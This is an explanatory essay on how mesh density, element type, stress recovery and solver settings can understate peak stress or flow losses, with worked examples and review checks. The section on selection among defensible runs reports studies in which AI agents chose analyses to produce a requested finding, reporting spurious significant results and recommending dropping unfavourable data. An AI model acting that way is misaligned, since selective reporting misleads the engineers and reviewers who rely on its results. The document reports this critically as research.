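# How mesh and solver choices can hide structural and flow failures, and which of them a reviewer can check

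## What a simulation reports and which choices shape the answer

Engineers use computer simulation to predict how a part will carry its load, or how a fluid will move through it, before it is built. Finite element analysis, the standard method for stress, divides a solid part into small blocks called elements. The analyst assumes a simple pattern of movement inside each element, and the program solves for the movements that put all the elements in balance with the load. It then calculates stress from how much each element stretches. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) similarly divides the flow region into cells and balances the mass, momentum and energy that pass from each cell to its neighbours. The elements or cells together are called the mesh.

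A simulation produces thousands or millions of values, but the design decision usually depends on one, called the quantity of interest, such as the peak stress in a bracket, the drag of a wing or the pressure loss along a duct. The engineer passes or fails the part by comparing this quantity with an allowable value, the highest stress or loss that the design rules permit. A design brief normally fixes the shape, material, load and allowable value, but seldom the mesh or the point at which the solver stops. Those choices also change the result, sometimes enough to matter, as with Sleipner A, a concrete offshore platform that sank in 1991 after its finite element analysis had underestimated the shear stress in a wall.

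### A bracket and a duct, from drawing to number

*A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) presents a system in which a language model turns a written request into input for human-written finite element code. The demonstration part is an L-shaped steel bracket, 10 mm thick, with arms 80 mm long and 20 mm wide, a bolt hole of 4 mm radius and a 5 mm fillet (a rounded inner corner). The steel yields (starts to deform permanently) at 250 MPa. The request fixes the bracket's underside and applies a shear load of 50 MPa to the top face in 40 steps.

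The numerical choices begin with the mesh. The system generated one with only 790 elements, and the solver worked through the load steps. Post-processing then combined the stress components at each point into the von Mises stress, a single value that engineers compare with the yield stress. This stage includes stress recovery, which averages or extrapolates the stresses inside elements to produce the values that the analyst plots and reports. The peak stress was above 400 MPa, at the hole and the fillet, and the result arrived 87.5 seconds after the request. Upadhyay and Reinhart present the case as a demonstration of the workflow and state that it is not a mesh-converged assessment. A better mesh would be very unlikely to show that the bracket is strong enough, since the simulated part yields as a whole at about 21 MPa of applied load, less than half of what it has to carry.

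When the stress is closer to the limit, the mesh can determine whether a part passes. The same paper models a flat plate with a round hole under a tensile stress of 100 MPa, for which theory gives a peak of three times that, 300 MPa, at the edge of the hole. The computed peak was 188 MPa with 164 elements and 300 MPa with about 6,000. If the plate were made of the bracket's steel and the yield stress were the allowable value, the plate would pass on the coarse mesh, with the peak 25% below the limit, and fail on the fine mesh, with the peak 20% above it. Both runs finish normally. Stress recovery can lower the peak further. Upadhyay and Reinhart found that one common method, fitting a smooth field to the von Mises stress over the whole part, lowered it by 10 to 15% even on an adequate mesh.

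For the duct, the most useful example is an old one. Hosder, Grossman and colleagues, in *Observations on CFD Simulation Uncertainties*, took a channel that narrows to a throat and widens again, in which air passes the speed of sound and then slows abruptly through a shock. The "load" here is the ratio of exit pressure to inlet pressure. Their quantity of interest was nozzle efficiency: the energy drop between inlet and exit, divided by the drop in an expansion to the same exit pressure without losses. (Many duct designers would quote total-pressure loss instead, the mechanical energy per unit volume that the flow loses to friction and mixing.)

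They ran the channel on up to five meshes, with two turbulence models (formulas for the effect of eddies too small for the mesh to follow) and two flux limiters (methods that suppress false ripples near a shock). They also varied the wall shape and the position of the exit. The result was "a cloud of results that a reasonably informed user may obtain". Without the coarsest mesh, which they thought an experienced user would avoid, the efficiency of the original duct varied by about 4% with a weak shock and 10% with a strong one. For a designer who cares about losses, the strong-shock difference is larger than 10%. Efficiency ranged from 0.722 to 0.794, so the loss was 27.8% with the least favorable settings and 20.6%, about a quarter less, with the most favorable.

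### Three kinds of error

Yeo's formulas, in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate the ways in which such a number can go wrong. Yeo (2020), in *A Summary of Industrial Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, compares four values of the same quantity: the real one, the exact solution of the chosen equations ("model"), the exact solution of those equations once a mesh has replaced the continuous part or flow ("mesh"), and the value that the computer returns ("computed"). Added up, the differences give the total error:

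computed − real = (model − real) + (mesh − model) + (computed − mesh)

The first bracket is modelling error, which arises when the equations, loads or boundaries differ from reality. The second is discretization error, which depends on the mesh and the elements. The third is iterative error, the distance between the solver's current answer and the answer it would eventually reach on the same mesh, plus a usually tiny round-off error from the computer's limited number of digits. Solvers track progress with the residual, the amount by which the current answer fails to satisfy the discretized equations. A low residual is evidence only about iterative error, so the coarse plate could have had a residual of zero and still shown 188 MPa.

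According to Yeo, discretization error is usually the largest numerical error and the hardest to estimate, and analysts commonly keep iterative error at least ten to a hundred times smaller. For flow problems of any complexity, discretization error can be estimated only after a solution has been computed, for instance by comparing runs on several meshes. Incomplete convergence of the iterations blurs that comparison. *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) calls for iterative and round-off error to be small before anyone tries to isolate discretization error.

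The error terms can also have opposite signs and cancel, so agreement with a test does not prove that each error is small. In one series of weak-shock simulations, Hosder and colleagues matched the measured wall pressures downstream of the shock most closely on their second-coarsest mesh, and the results on finer meshes were further from the measurements.

### Six choices with more than one defensible setting

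The analyst has reasonable latitude in each of the following.

1. Mesh density. Small elements everywhere waste computing time, and NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, accepts large ones away from the region of interest. How small they must be near a fillet depends on how steeply the stress changes there, which the analyst does not know before the first run. A mesh convergence study, which repeats the calculation on finer meshes to see whether the quantity of interest settles, needs at least three runs to draw a curve.

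2. Element type. The simplest triangles and tetrahedra hold one stress value throughout, while quadratic elements let the stress vary inside them at a higher cost each. Upadhyay and Reinhart used quadratic tetrahedra for a bending beam and linear triangles for a rubber-like membrane, and came within about 0.2% of the reference displacement in both cases on their finest meshes. Either type can serve if the mesh suits it.

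3. Singularity handling. At an inner corner drawn with no radius, or at the edge of a clamp, the mathematical model can give infinite stress, and the computed value climbs for as long as the analyst refines the mesh. Reading the stress somewhere else is then sensible. Upadhyay and Reinhart read their beam at 20, 50 and 100 mm from the clamp. How far away is far enough remains a judgement, and a real fillet drawn as a sharp corner does not become harmless because the analyst looks elsewhere.

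4. Wall treatment. Flow slows to rest in a thin layer along a wall. The analyst can resolve that layer with very fine cells, or use a wall function, a formula that stands in for it. The measure is y+, the distance from the wall to the first computed point in units set by viscosity and wall friction. Hosder and colleagues give a y+ of about 1 as general practice without wall functions. The turbulence model is tied up with this choice, and in their strong-shock duct it alone moved the efficiency by up to 9%.

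5. Domain extent. Every flow model has to end somewhere. The duct experiment had a nominal exit 8.65 throat heights downstream and a physical exit at 14.44. Moving the computed exit to the physical one changed the weak-shock efficiency by up to 6.9% when Hosder and colleagues also applied the pressure measured there, and by about 1% when they kept the old pressure.

6. Convergence tolerance, the point at which the solver stops. With one of the two flux limiters, the duct's residuals did not fall even tenfold on the finer meshes, yet the efficiency settled to within small oscillations. A strict residual rule would have thrown out usable results. The Journal of Fluids Engineering requires authors to establish grid convergence but to address iterative convergence only "when appropriate", which leaves room for judgement.

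Mesh density and element type affect discretization error, and convergence tolerance affects iterative error. Wall treatment and domain extent mainly affect modelling error (Yeo lists domain size in this category). A singularity is also mainly a modelling error, because the infinite stress is already in the equations. A mesh convergence study cannot correct modelling errors. If a duct model's exit is in the wrong place, for example, refining the mesh makes the solution more precise but does not remove the error caused by the exit's position.

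### Why the files do not settle the motive

Suppose a reviewer opens a submission (the report, input files, mesh and solver output) and finds very few elements around a fillet. The analyst may have reused the element size from an older model, a habit that NAFEMS reports seeing and calls bad practice. The computer may have run out of memory and the software tried again with a coarser mesh, as Upadhyay and Reinhart's system does automatically. Or the analyst may have run three meshes and submitted the one whose peak stress fell below the allowable value. The mesh, input file and solver output can be identical in all three cases. A reviewer could tell them apart from a complete log of earlier runs, but a submission need not include one.

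The nearest experimental evidence comes from data analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing prior beliefs about four scientific questions, let each agent try 100 statistical specifications, and had it report one. The reports leaned towards the assigned beliefs, but an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw only a structured summary of the chosen analysis, which is about as much as a published paper gives its readers, and most of the analyses were sound when judged individually.

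A reviewer of a stress or flow calculation is in a better position than those experts, because the reviewer can test the number itself. A finer mesh gives 300 MPa at the edge of the plate's hole, whether the 188 MPa came from haste, a memory limit or a wish to pass. The reviewer can therefore catch a deliberately low figure without having to prove intent or accuse an honest analyst.

### Selection among many defensible runs

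An analyst can report a flattering result by choosing among runs that are all acceptable. Hosder and colleagues list twelve strong-shock efficiencies for the original duct, excluding the coarsest mesh. A run drawn at random from the twelve has an average efficiency of 0.762 (a 23.8% loss). The better of two random runs averages 0.779 (22.1%), and the best of all twelve is 0.794 (20.6%). An analyst who reports the best run therefore shows a loss 13% smaller than the average, without using any setting that a colleague would call wrong.

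Whoever picks the best-looking of several uncertain estimates should expect the truth to be worse, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. If the estimates scatter independently around the same true value in a bell curve, the better-looking of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations too favorable. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 estimates the figure is about two. Simulation settings do not behave like independent random draws, and the defensible ones span a limited range, so extra runs stop making the best result look better once the search reaches the edge of that range. A reviewer who narrows the range, for example by insisting on a mesh study, therefore removes room for selection however many runs the analyst made.

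AI systems make it faster to run many cases. An analyst who sets up each case by hand may stop at two, while Upadhyay and Reinhart's system ran 25 variants of a plate with a hole in under three minutes. Agents can also rank their own work to some extent. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found that picking the best of eight engineering attempts by the visible score kept about half of the possible gain.

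Whether agents use this leeway unprompted is less clear, and the direct evidence is again statistical. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effect and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a test fixed in advance. Looking at results before settling on an analysis is enough to raise the rate, even without intent to mislead. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings in commercial A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

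By contrast, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that telling agents to hold a prior belief barely moved their estimates. One of the two agents shifted its verdict while its regressions stayed much the same, and the other hardly changed. The instruction probably matters a great deal, because a request for one compelling finding invites search in a way that a stated belief may not. "Show that the bracket passes" is closer to the first kind of request. Still, the percentages should not be applied to engineering. Someone who searches long enough through data with no effect will always find a lucky result, whereas a well-resolved stress has one value, which limits what a search can find.

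### Three levels of review cost

The checks open to a reviewer fall into three levels, according to what the reviewer has to do.

The easiest level of review is reading the submission, which takes minutes and no computing. The reviewer looks for the element count, the final residuals, any second mesh, and where the analyst read the stress. This check depends on what the analyst chose to include.

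The next kind of check is a hand calculation or a short script run on the submitted files. For the plate, multiplying 100 MPa by three gives 300 MPa, which shows that the reported 188 MPa is too low. The bracket has no such formula, but dividing its volume of about 28,000 mm³ by its 790 elements gives an average of 35 mm³ per element. A regular tetrahedron of that volume has edges between 6 and 7 mm, while the curved face of the fillet is only about 8 mm long. The mesher may have used smaller elements there, so this estimate alone doesn't prove that the mesh is too coarse, but it gives the reviewer a reason to check the fillet.

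The most demanding level is a new simulation with a finer mesh, a longer domain or a tighter tolerance. It requires usable input files, software and someone who can run it, and the computing time varies enormously. The solver took under 40 seconds for the bracket. Hosder and colleagues' two-dimensional duct flow took roughly 1,170 hours of processor time on the finest mesh, using a six-processor machine from the early 2000s.

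## Mesh density and element type near stress concentrations

As an analyst refines a mesh, the computed deflection of a part converges sooner than the computed stress. Stress depends on how quickly displacement changes across the part, and an approximation can lie close to a curve and still have the wrong slope. If short straight lines replace a smooth curve, halving their length cuts the largest gap to a quarter but only halves the error in the slope.

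Elements behave in the same way. With h for the element size, the usual textbook rates are:

| Element | Displacement error shrinks with | Stress error shrinks with |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | h² | h |
| Quadratic | h³ | h² |

These rates hold where the exact stress varies smoothly and the mesh is already fine enough to capture it. Convergence is slower near a point load or a sharp inner corner, where the theoretical stress has no limit, as the software maker LUSAS warns its users. Where the rates hold, cutting the stress error tenfold in a solid part takes about 1,000 times as many linear elements, but only about 32 times as many quadratic ones.

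Upadhyay and Reinhart tested their system on a thick-walled cylinder under internal pressure, which has an exact solution. The error in the peak stress was 16% with 106 elements and fell below 1% beyond about 14,000. The elements were then roughly 11 times smaller in each direction and the error about 16 times smaller, so the stress converged slightly faster than first order. They also compared uniform coarse meshes with meshes refined only around a hole or notch. Local refinement cut the displacement error of a notched block from 9.4% to 1.9%, but it cut the peak-stress error of a plate with a hole only from 37% to 23%. The comparison is loose because the parts differ, but it suggests that a deflection that agrees with a test or a hand calculation is weak evidence that the peak stress is right.

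The direction of the error is also more predictable for deflection. Under given loads, a standard displacement-based element with exact integration can only err by making the part as a whole too stiff. The error in stress at a point can go either way. *Finite Element Stress Extraction by the Complementary Energy Principle* (Yosibash, 1997) kept the mesh fixed and raised the polynomial order of the elements from 1 to 8, which has much the same effect as refining the mesh. Inside the material near the tip of a narrow elliptical hole, the main stress was 22% too high at order 1, 2% too low at order 4 and within 0.2% of the correct value at order 8. The peak stress at the edge itself is more likely to come out too low, because the program samples stress only at points further inside the material.

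### The plate with a hole, worked through

The German engineer Ernst Gustav Kirsch published the exact solution for a wide plate with a round hole in 1898. Let the hole have radius a and let the plate carry a tensile stress S far from it. The critical section is the line through the centre of the hole at right angles to the load. At a distance r from the centre, the stress along the load direction is

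stress = (S/2)(2 + a²/r² + 3a⁴/r⁴)

At the edge, where r = a, the bracket equals 6 and the stress is 3S. The stress drops to 2.44S at r = 1.1a and 1.93S at r = 1.25a. It falls most steeply at the edge, dropping by 0.07S between r = a and r = 1.01a.

Suppose square elements line the edge of the hole and the program reports the stress at their centres. Even if that stress is exactly right at the centres, it is lower than the stress at the edge. The last column of the table converts this shortfall into fatigue life, using a rule given below.

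| Element length | Elements around a quarter of the hole | Stress at element centre | Shortfall | Life overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a | 3 | 1.93S | 36% | 9 |
| 0.2a | 8 | 2.44S | 19% | 2.8 |
| 0.1a | 16 | 2.69S | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.05a | 31 | 2.83S | 6% | 1.3 |

The shortfall roughly halves each time the element size is halved, which is again the first-order rate. Eight elements around a quarter circle leave the peak a fifth too low, even though the mesh looks adequate on a plot. The error in the von Mises stress is slightly larger because, away from the edge, the plate also carries some tension across the section (0.22S at r = 1.1a), and a second tension of this size lowers the von Mises value. At the element centre, the von Mises stress is 22% low for elements of 0.2a and 40% low for elements of 0.5a.

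Accuracy near a hole depends on the element length divided by the hole radius. NAFEMS notes that an element size proven on one model carries over to another only if the stress gradients are similar. It adds that strengthening a region can attract more load to it and steepen the gradient at its fillets, in which case the improved design needs a finer mesh than the old one. Straight-sided elements introduce a separate error because they replace a curved edge with flat facets. A finer mesh follows the curve more closely, so part of the change in results between two meshes may come from the improved geometry.

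A fixed element size is least accurate for small holes, because the zone of high stress shrinks with the hole while the peak stays at three times the applied stress. Upadhyay and Reinhart used an optimiser to find the hole radius between 5 and 35 mm that minimised the peak stress in a plate. It selected 5 mm, the smallest allowed, with a reported peak of 189 MPa. If that plate carried the 100 MPa of their validation case, the peak should in theory be 300 MPa or slightly more, and most of the apparent benefit came from the mesh. A lighter load would also explain the low peak, so a reviewer would check the load first and then count the elements around the hole.

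Visible refinement around a hole also does not show that the mesh is fine enough. In the comparison of local refinement, the mesher made the elements at the hole as small as the rule required, but the peak stress was still only about 231 MPa, so that plate also passes against a yield stress limit of 250 MPa.

### When a low peak matters

The shortfall in stress causes a larger error in the predicted life of a part under fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated load. Engineers commonly describe the number of cycles to failure N by a line on a logarithmic plot, N = C/σᵐ, where σ is the range of stress in each cycle, C is a constant of the material and m is the slope of the S-N curve. With m = 5, a stress that is 19% too low makes the predicted life about 2.9 times too long, since (1/0.81)⁵ ≈ 2.9. A part cleared for 2.9 million cycles would then fail at around one million. The factor is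 1.9 with m = 3, a common value for welded steel, and about 8 with m = 10.

An error in the peak stress at a notch may be harmless under a single steady load. *Stress Concentrations and Static Failure for Common Elements used in Finite Element* (Rencis and Terdalkar, 2007) gives the usual rule. For a ductile material, defined as one that stretches by more than 5% before it breaks, the designer ignores the stress concentration because the metal yields only locally at the notch. For brittle materials other than castings, the designer applies it in full. A ductile steel plate whose peak stress exceeds yield at the edge of a hole can therefore be acceptable under steady tension, even though it fails a rule that compares peak stress with yield. A reviewer who finds a coarse mesh at a notch should ask which failure the calculation is meant to rule out before requesting a new mesh.

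### Elements that cannot follow the stress

Truss and beam elements, which represent a member as a line, leave out stress concentrations. Rencis and Terdalkar point out that these elements assume the simple stress pattern of a uniform bar. To account for a hole or a step in the member, the analyst has to multiply the calculated stress by a factor from a handbook. Without this factor, the calculated stress in a member under tension with a small round hole is about one third of the true peak, however many elements the model contains.

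Plane and solid elements do include the concentration, but their accuracy in bending varies greatly. *Performance of continuum and shell elements for linear analysis of bending problems*, an example in the manual for the widely used commercial program Abaqus, loads a slender cantilever at its free end and divides the computed deflection by the value from beam theory. It also computes the external pressure at which a thin ring buckles. The meshes are deliberately coarse and, according to the manual, should not be taken as good practice. The table below gives results for the cantilever with four layers of elements through its depth and four elements along its length, and for the ring on the finer of its two meshes. The stress column describes a part under a given load.

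| Element | Cantilever deflection, computed/true | Buckling pressure, computed/true | Peak bending stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-node triangle | 0.012 | 24 | Far too low |
| Four-node tetrahedron | 0.002 | 17 | Far too low |
| Four-node quadrilateral, full integration | 0.034 | 8.7 | Far too low |
| Eight-node brick, reduced integration | 1.05 | 0.97 | Somewhat low at the surface |
| Twenty-node quadratic brick | 0.99 | 1.00 | Close |

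The triangle and the tetrahedron each have a single stress value. Bending stress runs from tension on one face of a beam to compression on the other, so a stack of these elements can only approximate it in steps. The elements also have to distort in shear to follow the bent shape, which makes them stiffer still. Near a hole of radius a, the single value applies best at the element's centroid. The centroid is a third of the triangle's height from the hole's edge if one side lies on the edge, and two thirds if only a corner touches it. Triangles 0.3a high therefore give the stresses at about r = 1.1a or r = 1.2a, where r is the distance from the hole's center.

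Linear elements will still give accurate results if there are enough of them. Upadhyay and Reinhart had an error of 8.8% in the deflection of their rubber-like membrane with 71 linear triangles, and needed more than 37,000 to calculate it accurately. A reviewer can find the element type in the input file. If a part that bends is meshed with linear tetrahedra, rerunning the same mesh with quadratic ones will usually show the error.

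### False shear in four-node elements

The quadrilateral in the table fails because it is too stiff in bending. When a piece of a beam bends, its long edges curve into arcs and its ends turn to stay at right angles to them, so no shear occurs. A four-node element has only straight edges, so when its corners move as the beam's would, it becomes a trapezoid. Its corner angles change, and the program counts that change as shear. Engineers call this parasitic shear, and they call the extra stiffness it causes shear locking.

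Take an element of length L and depth D, and bend it to a curvature κ. Measure x along the element and y across it, both from its centre. Both the real beam and the element stretch by κy. The element adds a false shear strain of size κx. It also cannot narrow or widen across its depth, as a real material does in proportion to Poisson's ratio ν, the sideways contraction divided by the stretch. With E for the elastic modulus (the stiffness of the material in tension), the energy per unit volume is

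- in the real beam: ½E(κy)²
- in the element: ½[E/(1 − ν²)](κy)² + ½[E/(2(1 + ν))](κx)²

The average of y² over the element is D²/12 and the average of x² is L²/12. Dividing the second energy by the first gives the excess stiffness:

R = 1/(1 − ν²) + (L/D)²/(2(1 + ν))

For steel (ν = 0.3), R, the ratio of the element's bending stiffness to the correct stiffness, is 1.48 for a square element and 7.25 for an element four times as long as it is deep. Under a given bending moment, the square element rotates by 67% of the correct amount and the long one by 14%. The bending stress drops with the curvature, to about 74% and 15% of the true value. *A modified four-node rectangular element* (Freund and Salonen, 2019) starts from the same two deformed shapes, which it takes from Cook's textbook on finite elements, and its two energies give the same ratio.

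The formula also accounts for the Abaqus results. The cantilever there has ν = 0, so R = 1 + (L/D)²/2. In a beam with several layers of elements, D is the depth of the whole beam, because the false shear depends only on element length. Adding layers should therefore not change the deflection, and it is 0.034 of the true value with one, two or four layers. That ratio implies elements about 7.5 times as long as the beam is deep. The formula then predicts ratios of 0.12 for elements half as long and 0.36 for elements a quarter as long, compared with 0.125 and 0.363 in the manual.

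The three equal results could mislead a reviewer. An analyst could run one, two and four layers, get the same deflection to two significant figures, and present this as a mesh convergence study, even though the answer is about 29 times too small. NAFEMS states that two meshes with the same result must already have converged, but it also asks the analyst to split the elements in all directions, which these meshes don't do. One run with the elements also split along the beam would have exposed the error.

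Everyday cases are milder. Jefferson Lab's *Shear Locking*, a training note from a US accelerator laboratory, describes a beam that should deflect by 4.281 mm. Fully integrated eight-node bricks, the solid counterpart of the four-node element, give 2.98 mm, which is 30% too low but can still look plausible.

The two common remedies are quadratic elements, which have nodes at the middle of each side so their edges can curve, and incompatible-mode elements, which keep the four corner nodes and add bending shapes inside. Rectangular incompatible-mode elements come within 2% of the true deflection even with a single layer, but they are sensitive to shape. In the Abaqus tests, a trapezoidal skew of 15 degrees lowered their ratio of computed to true deflection from 0.997 to 0.411, and 45 degrees lowered it to 0.067. The quadratic quadrilateral stayed above 0.91 throughout. A reviewer can therefore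 judge little from the element name in the input file without also checking the element shapes where the part bends.

### When excess stiffness errs on the safe side

Under a given load, elements that are too stiff give deflections and stresses that are too low, which is unsafe. The errors are worse for buckling. On the coarser ring mesh, the triangles overstated the collapse pressure by a factor of 94 and the four-node quadrilaterals by a factor of 32, so a designer could approve a ring that collapses at a small fraction of its working pressure. Elements that are too stiff also give natural frequencies that are too high.

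The error becomes conservative when the model imposes a movement instead of a force, as when a bolt pulls a flange shut or a hot part expands between fixed supports. A stiffer part needs more force to take up the movement, so the support forces come out too high, and the stresses usually do too. This holds only for the stiff part itself, because it draws load away from any neighbouring parts that share the load, and their stresses come out too low.

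### Materials that hardly change volume

Rubber has a Poisson's ratio close to 0.5, which means it changes shape easily but hardly changes volume. At ν = 0.3, a material resists a change of volume about twice as strongly as it resists shear. That ratio rises to about 50 at ν = 0.49 and 500 at ν = 0.499. If an element's simple pattern of movement forces it to change volume, deforming it therefore takes a great deal of energy and it barely moves, which is called volumetric locking.

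Linear triangles are so vulnerable because a large mesh has about two triangles for every node, and each node can move in only two directions. If every triangle has to keep its area, these constraints use up all the available movement. The problem arises in solids and in long parts that cannot change thickness (plane strain), but not in thin sheets, which can become thinner. It also arises in metals once they yield, because plastic flow leaves their volume almost unchanged.

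Deflection under a given load comes out too low, and the von Mises stress is generally too low as well. The average of the three direct stresses often jumps between high and low values from one element to the next. This pattern appears in a plot of the average stress but not in a von Mises plot, because the von Mises formula leaves the average out. Upadhyay and Reinhart's system warns the user when Poisson's ratio exceeds 0.49 but still solves the problem with the same elements, so it is worth checking the log for such a warning.

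The usual remedy for volumetric locking is to relax the volume condition. Abaqus evaluates the change of volume at one point and the change of shape at several points in each of its standard linear solid and plane-strain elements. This removes the locking but not the false shear in bending, so its eight-node brick still gives only 3.4% of the cantilever's deflection.

### Reduced integration and hourglass modes

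A program finds an element's stiffness by sampling the strain at a few points inside it. For a four-node quadrilateral, full integration uses four points and reduced integration uses one, at the centre. Ansys' *Locking in a quadrilateral element* explains that the false shear is zero along the element's middle line, where x = 0, so sampling only at the centre removes it.

The single point also misses real bending. The stretch κy is zero at the centre too, so the program calculates no strain for an element in pure bending. This movement therefore requires no energy, and neighbouring elements can deform this way together, in a zigzag that looks like a row of hourglasses. A four-node element has two of these hourglass modes. Programs add a small artificial stiffness to suppress them. According to Abaqus, the bending behaviour of a single layer of elements depends entirely on that stiffness.

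More layers help, because each layer can then stretch or shorten as a whole. With n layers of equal thickness, the model includes the stretching of each layer but not the bending within it, which leaves out a share 1/n² of the true bending stiffness. The deflection should therefore be too large by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/n²):

| Layers | Predicted deflection ratio | Abaqus, eight-node brick | Stress in the outer layer, computed/true surface value |
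|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

The last column comes from the same reasoning. The program calculates the outermost stress at the middle of the outer layer, where it equals n/(n + 1) times the stress at the surface. With four layers, which the manual calls acceptable, the deflection is 5% too large and the surface stress about 20% too low. An engineer who sees that the deflection is slightly overestimated may conclude that the whole analysis is conservative, even though it underestimates the surface stress, which is the quantity of interest.

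With a single layer of elements, Abaqus's more elaborate hourglass control brings the deflection to within 2%, at least in linear elastic material. The hourglass setting therefore matters as much as the element type, and it normally appears in the input file. If the artificial stiffness resists too much of the deformation, a reviewer may see the zigzag in an enlarged plot of the deformed shape, or a large artificial energy in the output. Doubling the number of layers tests whether the deflection and surface stress depend on the mesh.

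### Losing the peak after the solver has finished

Upadhyay and Reinhart lost 10 to 15% of the peak stress when they recovered stresses by fitting the von Mises stress over the whole part. Such a fit minimises the mismatch over the entire area, and a narrow peak covers little of that area. At this level of error, a true peak of 300 MPa is calculated as 255 to 270 MPa, and with an S-N slope of 5 the predicted life is 1.7 to 2.3 times the true life. They instead fitted each stress component separately and calculated the von Mises stress from the components at the critical point. The plate then reached the theoretical stress concentration factor of 3 on a moderate mesh and stayed there with further refinement. A mesh convergence study may not reveal the loss, because using the same recovery method on every mesh repeats its bias.

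The percentages come from one group's work on one kind of plate, and other methods will lose more or less. The Kirsch plate shows how much the error can vary. With elements of 0.2a, the centres of the first two lie at 1.1a and 1.3a, where the stress is 2.44S and 1.82S. Reporting the first value unchanged gives a stress 19% low at the edge. Extending a straight line through both values to the edge gives 2.75S, which is 8% low, and averaging them gives 2.13S, which is 29% low. An analyst could choose between these three results in a plotting menu without changing the underlying solution.

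The result also depends on whether the stress components are averaged before the von Mises stress is calculated or the von Mises values are averaged afterwards, and neither order is always better. If neighbouring elements carry 200 MPa of tension and 200 MPa of compression, averaging the components gives zero at the shared node, while averaging the von Mises values gives 200 MPa. Averaging the components worked well at the edge of the hole, where the stress changes in size but hardly in direction. At a joint between two materials, or where two plates meet, averaging the components across the boundary can erase a real stress.

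A model can also understate the peak stress at a free edge, such as the edge of an empty hole. Nothing pushes or pulls on that edge, so the stress at right angles to it must be zero. Yosibash found that stresses taken directly from the solution can be far from zero there. For a round hole, this false stress fell from 0.80 to 0.001, in the units of his model, as the element order rose from 1 to 8. For a narrow ellipse with a concentration factor of 39, it fell only from 16.5 to 11.5. A false stress a fifth the size of the real one makes the von Mises stress 8% too low if the two have the same sign and 11% too high if they have opposite signs. In all of Yosibash's direct results at the tensile edge, the false stress was tensile, which is unsafe because it lowers the von Mises stress.

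Better recovery does not remove the problem everywhere. Yosibash notes that patch recovery, a popular method that fits a smooth stress field to small groups of elements, performs poorly where the gradient is steep, as it is around the peak. His own method solves a small separate problem in a circle or half circle around the point of interest. It was much more accurate at most of the points he tested, but on ordinary refined meshes its accuracy at the edge of the hole declined as the hole became narrower. A reviewer who has the stress components can check the free edge without knowing the recovery method. If there is a sizeable stress at right angles to the edge, the reported peak is not yet reliable.

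## Sharp corners and point supports, where computed stress has no limit

The mesh errors described so far shrink as the analyst refines the mesh, but at a singularity, such as a sharp inner corner or a point support, the computed stress keeps growing without limit. Real materials don't have infinite stress. The infinity comes from classical elasticity, the theory ordinary stress programs use. *The problem of sharp notch in microstructured solids* (2025) uses a theory of elasticity that accounts for the material's internal structure and finds that the strain at a sharp notch stays finite.

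### How fast the stress grows

Williams worked out the stress near the tip of a plate corner in *Stress Singularities Resulting From Various Boundary Conditions in Angular Corners of Plates* (1952). Close to the tip it has the form

stress = K r^(λ − 1) f(θ)

where r is the distance from the tip, K depends on the load and the part, and f depends only on direction. The conditions on the two faces of the corner determine λ. If both faces are free and the load pulls the corner open, λ is the smallest positive solution of

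sin(λα) = −λ sin α

where α is the angle that the material fills. For a flat surface (α = 180°), λ is 1 and the stress is finite. For larger angles λ is below 1, so the stress grows without limit as r shrinks. A 90-degree notch leaves 270 degrees of material, which reduces the equation to sin(270° × λ) = λ. The solution is 0.5445, the value that Hills (2011) uses, so the stress grows as r^(−0.455). The program calculates its nearest stress at a fixed fraction of an element from the corner, so each halving of the element size multiplies the computed peak by 2^0.455, or 1.37.

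Supports can have the same effect. Williams found that a corner with one clamped face and one free face can have infinite stress even when the material fills less than 180 degrees. A plain rectangular beam therefore has a singularity where its free surface meets a rigid clamp. The strength of the singularity depends on Poisson's ratio. Sinclair, in *Stress singularities in classical elasticity–I*, gives an exponent of −0.41 for rubber and no singularity for a material with a Poisson's ratio of zero. Williams's equation for this case gives about −0.29 for steel.

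Stress rises faster near a point support than near a sharp corner. The support force must pass through every small sphere around the point, and a sphere of radius r has an area proportional to r², so the stress grows as r^(−2) as r shrinks. The displacement at the point also grows without limit, so a solid part held at single nodes sinks further into its supports each time the mesh is refined.

The exponents in the table come from Sinclair's review, and the value for a typical weld toe comes from *Rapid evaluation of notch stress intensity factors using the peak stress method*, by Meneghetti, Campagnolo and colleagues. The last column follows from the exponent.

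| Location | Exponent of r | Rise in peak when element size is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Point force or support on a solid | −2 | 300% |
| Line force or support | −1 | 100% |
| Crack tip | −0.5 | 41% |
| 90-degree notch, pulled open | −0.455 | 37% |
| Right-angled keyway in a twisted shaft | −0.33 | 26% |
| Weld toe (135-degree opening) | −0.326 | 25% |
| Edge of a clamped steel face | −0.29 | 22% |
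| 90-degree notch, sheared | −0.09 | 7% |
| Sudden jump in shear along a surface | logarithmic | Equal steps, so a falling percentage |

The cases in the last two rows are the hardest to spot. An analyst who accepts any peak stress that changes by less than 10% between meshes would accept the one at a purely sheared notch, although the exact stress there is infinite.

### Steps that grow and steps that shrink

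The steps in stress between meshes are more informative than the percentage changes. If the computed stress at a sharp 90-degree corner is 100 MPa on the first mesh, halving the element size three times gives 137, 188 and 258 MPa, so the steps grow from 37 to 51 to 70 MPa. At a filleted corner the steps eventually shrink, as they did at the edge of the Kirsch hole. Three meshes with the same refinement ratio give two steps to compare. A background stress that is the same on every mesh doesn't affect the steps, but it makes the percentage changes smaller.

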